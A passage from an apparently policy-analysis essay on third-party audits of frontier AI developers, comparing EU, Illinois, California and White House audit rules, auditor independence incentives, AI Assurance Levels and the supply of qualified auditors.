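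It is not yet clear whether the audits lead to penalties. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, but it had opened that investigation two years earlier, before the first audits were due. Someone would also have to repeat a random sample of the audits to find out how many faults the auditors missed or left out, because negative opinions don't show this.

We predict that auditors will keep reporting clear breaches, such as a missing complaints form, but will seldom reject a platform's judgement about broad risks, such as its effect on elections. A client can easily dispute a finding about broad risks, and an auditor's leniency about them is harder to prove later. The prediction is wrong if auditors reject many of these risk assessments, or if repeat audits turn up no more faults in them than the first audits did.

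### Illinois: a duty to be audited

DLA Piper (2026) describes the Illinois act as the only American AI law that requires a third-party audit. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must have a yearly audit from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

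The act gives auditors some useful rights and duties. The auditor must get all the materials she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Her report must describe her methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can't tie her fee to the result, but it can still hire someone else next year, so the $40,000 loss in the renewal example remains.

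The penalties are weak. A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a moderately thorough audit costs about that much or more, so a developer could skip its first audit, pay the maximum fine and be no worse off financially. The maximum rises to $3 million for later violations, and bad publicity may deter a large company more than either fine. A safer way to save money would be to hire a cheap auditor. The act requires "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI auditing has few such standards.

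The developer also writes much of the standard it is audited against. The act requires it to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and fines it for violating that framework. Suppose one developer promises that outsiders will test every major model for eight weeks before release, while another promises to involve outsiders "where appropriate". If both allow six weeks, only the first has broken its promise. The auditor can honestly report that the second developer complied, even though both allowed the same amount of testing.

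Checking the auditor would also be hard. To protect its secrets, the developer may restrict her from taking notes or from copying and keeping documents. Without these working papers, a later reviewer can't tell whether she missed a fault or hid it. The developer could instead store her notes under seal on its own premises, where a reviewer could read them.

The state receives the report with the developer's redactions, because the provision that gives officials access on request allows them. Lawmakers apparently expected officials to have an unredacted version sometimes, since the act exempts unredacted versions in the state's possession from freedom of information requests. But the attorney general might need a subpoena or a lawsuit to see the redacted parts, although she would need that evidence to decide whether to sue.

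The act already makes large developers share the cost of administering it. Illinois could expand this charge to pay for repeat audits of a random sample, without creating a new fund.

We predict that most of the first reports will find that developers substantially complied, and that developers will replace measurable promises in their frameworks with vaguer ones. Several reports of serious departures, or frameworks with more deadlines and numerical limits than before, would be evidence against this.

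### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", a version of the licensed private verifiers discussed earlier. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must also set procedures for suspending verifiers for reasons such as conflicts of interest or misleading audit reports. Verifiers must report every year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding, but they don't have to publish their findings, and developers don't have to hire them.

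According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill told courts to presume, when an injured person sued, that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care unless that person proved otherwise. In the final version, an audit under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. The change makes a certificate less valuable to a developer that would shop for one, but it also gives careful developers less reason to want an audit.

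Suppose a clean report would save a developer $1 million in court, while an adverse report would cost it $5 million because an injured person could use it as evidence. With the careful auditor from the standing example, a developer that knows its system is sound expects to gain

0.95 × $1 million − 0.05 × $5 million = $700,000

before paying for the audit. A developer that knows its system is faulty expects to lose

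0.80 × $5 million − 0.20 × $1 million = $3.8 million.

The first has a reason to join, and the second has a reason to stay away. This would help the public if people knew who had stayed away, but the act doesn't create a list of audited developers.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An auditor must keep her evidence for ten years, and her report must describe any gaps in her access. These are good rules, but the report goes to the company she audited, and the act doesn't require anyone to publish it.

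The act bars an auditor from seeking or accepting a job with a company while she is auditing it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version also barred her from taking one for 12 months afterwards. In the earlier example, staying silent was worth $300,000 to an auditor because it improved her chance of a job at the developer. Under the final text, she can start discussing that job the day after the audit ends, so staying silent is still worth most or all of the $300,000.

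The agency investigates when it receives a complaint. A developer whose auditor was too lenient has no reason to complain, but one whose auditor was strict may complain to discredit her. The public never sees the audit report, so it can't complain either. The auditor's own staff are therefore the most likely to report leniency. The act protects them from retaliation, but they may still not want their firm to lose a client.

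We predict that few developers with serious known problems will hire a verifier under SB 813, and that developers will file more complaints under AB 1405 than people who think an auditor was too lenient will. The agency could avoid the second problem by inspecting a random sample of audit files itself, if its powers allow that. MLex (2026) expects other states to follow California next year, so they may copy these gaps.

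### The EU code of practice and its exemption

The EU's code calls for developers of the most capable models to add testing by qualified outside evaluators to their own, and to give those evaluators adequate access and time. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the AI Act's own duties apply whether or not a developer signs. The Commission can enforce those duties from 2 August 2026, and its AI Office can carry out evaluations or appoint experts to do so. These are the strongest answers in the table to the third and fifth questions, provided the AI Office has enough staff to use its powers.

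A developer can go without an outside evaluator if its model is similarly safe or safer than one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exemption rewards a developer for failing to find an outside evaluator. Suppose an evaluation would delay a release by two weeks, and each week is worth $20 million to the developer. The developer then saves $40 million if nobody suitable applies. It can make that more likely by offering a low fee, demanding a veto over publication or announcing the work when the main evaluators are busy, and each of these could look like an ordinary business decision.

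We predict that developers will rely on the exemptions most when they are in a hurry, which is when outside testing is most needed. The AI Office could prevent some of this by asking evaluators why they didn't apply, or by naming an evaluator whenever a developer's search for one fails. The prediction is wrong if developers appoint outside evaluators for nearly every major release without such pressure.

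### The White House accord and the federal proposals

The accord asks each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The committee receives the findings and must ensure that any problems are fixed, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

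The committee's role is the accord's most useful part, because a board committee can delay a release before any harm occurs. But the committee is part of the company, and the accord doesn't require it to publish the auditor's findings or its own decisions. If a company breaks its promise by ignoring a finding, outsiders may never know.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the meeting, but neither company is among the six signatories. A signatory that breaks the accord mainly risks its reputation, and only if somebody can see the breach.

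We predict that every signatory will announce that it has an outside auditor, but that the announcements will contain too little information for readers to compare the companies. If a signatory published a seriously adverse report in full, that would be evidence against this prediction.

The accord leaves open whether its steps will become law. On 10 September 2026, MLex described federal AI legislation as stalled, and neither the proposed FRONTIER Act nor the Great American AI Act had passed. The latter is a bipartisan discussion draft from two members of Congress. According to DLA Piper, it would have the federal government license and oversee verification organisations that developers would hire. That would improve the answer to the third question, but the answer to the first would still be the developer.

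A federal law could also replace the Illinois audit. Illinois lets developers follow federal rules or guidance instead of its own, if these require audits and incident reports that are about as strict or stricter. The accord is too vague to meet that condition.

### How much assurance an audit gives

Two audits can follow the same rules and still differ greatly in what they could have found. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost estimates are rough, and their dates, from January 2026, assume early investment.

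| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What it can still miss | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the areas sampled, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
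| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly tests the model from outside and accepts the company's statements without checking them. She might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, she repeats some of the company's own tests, reads records of its decisions and interviews staff in several departments. At AAL-3, she can examine any part of the company and follow major decisions as they happen. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections, several independently chosen teams and checks on the computer hardware, and could support a treaty between countries that don't trust each other.

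Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies. An AAL-1 audit seems a poor defence against a developer that wants to hide something, and is more useful for catching careless mistakes that a developer wants to find.

Higher levels also require more independence. AAL-2 calls for cooling-off periods, disclosed contract terms and auditors with several sources of income. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. An Illinois audit paid for by the developer therefore can't reach AAL-3, however much access the auditor gets. The 12-month rule that California dropped would have provided one of the AAL-2 safeguards.

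Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment that doesn't come directly from the audited company. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in that company and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. The company would then lose more by refusing than it would under rules that only let the auditor mention the refusal.

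They also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. A yearly audit suits a company's decision-making procedures, which change slowly, but it is much less informative about a model that the company updates every few weeks.

### Are there enough auditors for strict rules?

People who understand leading AI models well enough to audit them have often worked for the companies that make them, and many own shares in those companies. Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding them all could leave too few auditors. If nobody can satisfy a rule, regulators may grant exemptions or accept auditors who are independent but can't recognise a fault.

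The number of auditors needed depends on how thorough the audits are. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI uses six people for four months, or two person-years of work. One such audit a year at each of six developers would need 12 full-time auditors. Suppose that 100 people in the world are qualified and that strict rules exclude 60 of them. The remaining 40 could still supply three separate teams for each developer, which would take 36 people. But if an AAL-3 audit needed 20 full-time people at each developer, the six audits would need 120, more than the whole pool of 100. On these illustrative figures, the shortage of auditors is a good reason to delay AAL-3 but a weak reason to relax the rules on who can do yearly audits.

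Organisations may be scarcer than people. An AI auditor that worked only for six leading developers, with its fees split equally among them, would get 16.7% of its fees from each. That exceeds the usual limit of 10% or 15% per client, so even with every possible client, the auditor would need other work or a higher limit.

However, many strict rules don't exclude anyone. A common fund can pay the same auditors the developer would have hired. A register of started audits, a deadline for publication and a larger fine for the developer don't require more auditors either. Repeating one audit in five does require more auditors, but it adds only about a fifth to the work. Central payment could ease the shortage, because an auditor paid by a fund no longer depends on developers for her fees.

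The objection is therefore strongest against long cooling-off periods and bans on past employment or shareholdings. As a compromise on these rules, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a recent employee answer a narrow technical question as a subcontractor but not lead the audit. They acknowledge that the lead auditor could become a front for the subcontractor. It would help to require the lead auditor to sign the findings and to publish who did which part of the work.

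Illinois's first audits are due in 2028 and California's registry in 2029, which leaves some time to train auditors. Firms are unlikely to hire and train many auditors unless they expect steady work, so keeping audits voluntary may keep the number of auditors small. Lawmakers could start with a few mandatory audits and announce in advance when the stricter rules on past employment and shareholdings will apply. Universities, accounting firms and evaluators would then know how many independent auditors they need to train, and by when.
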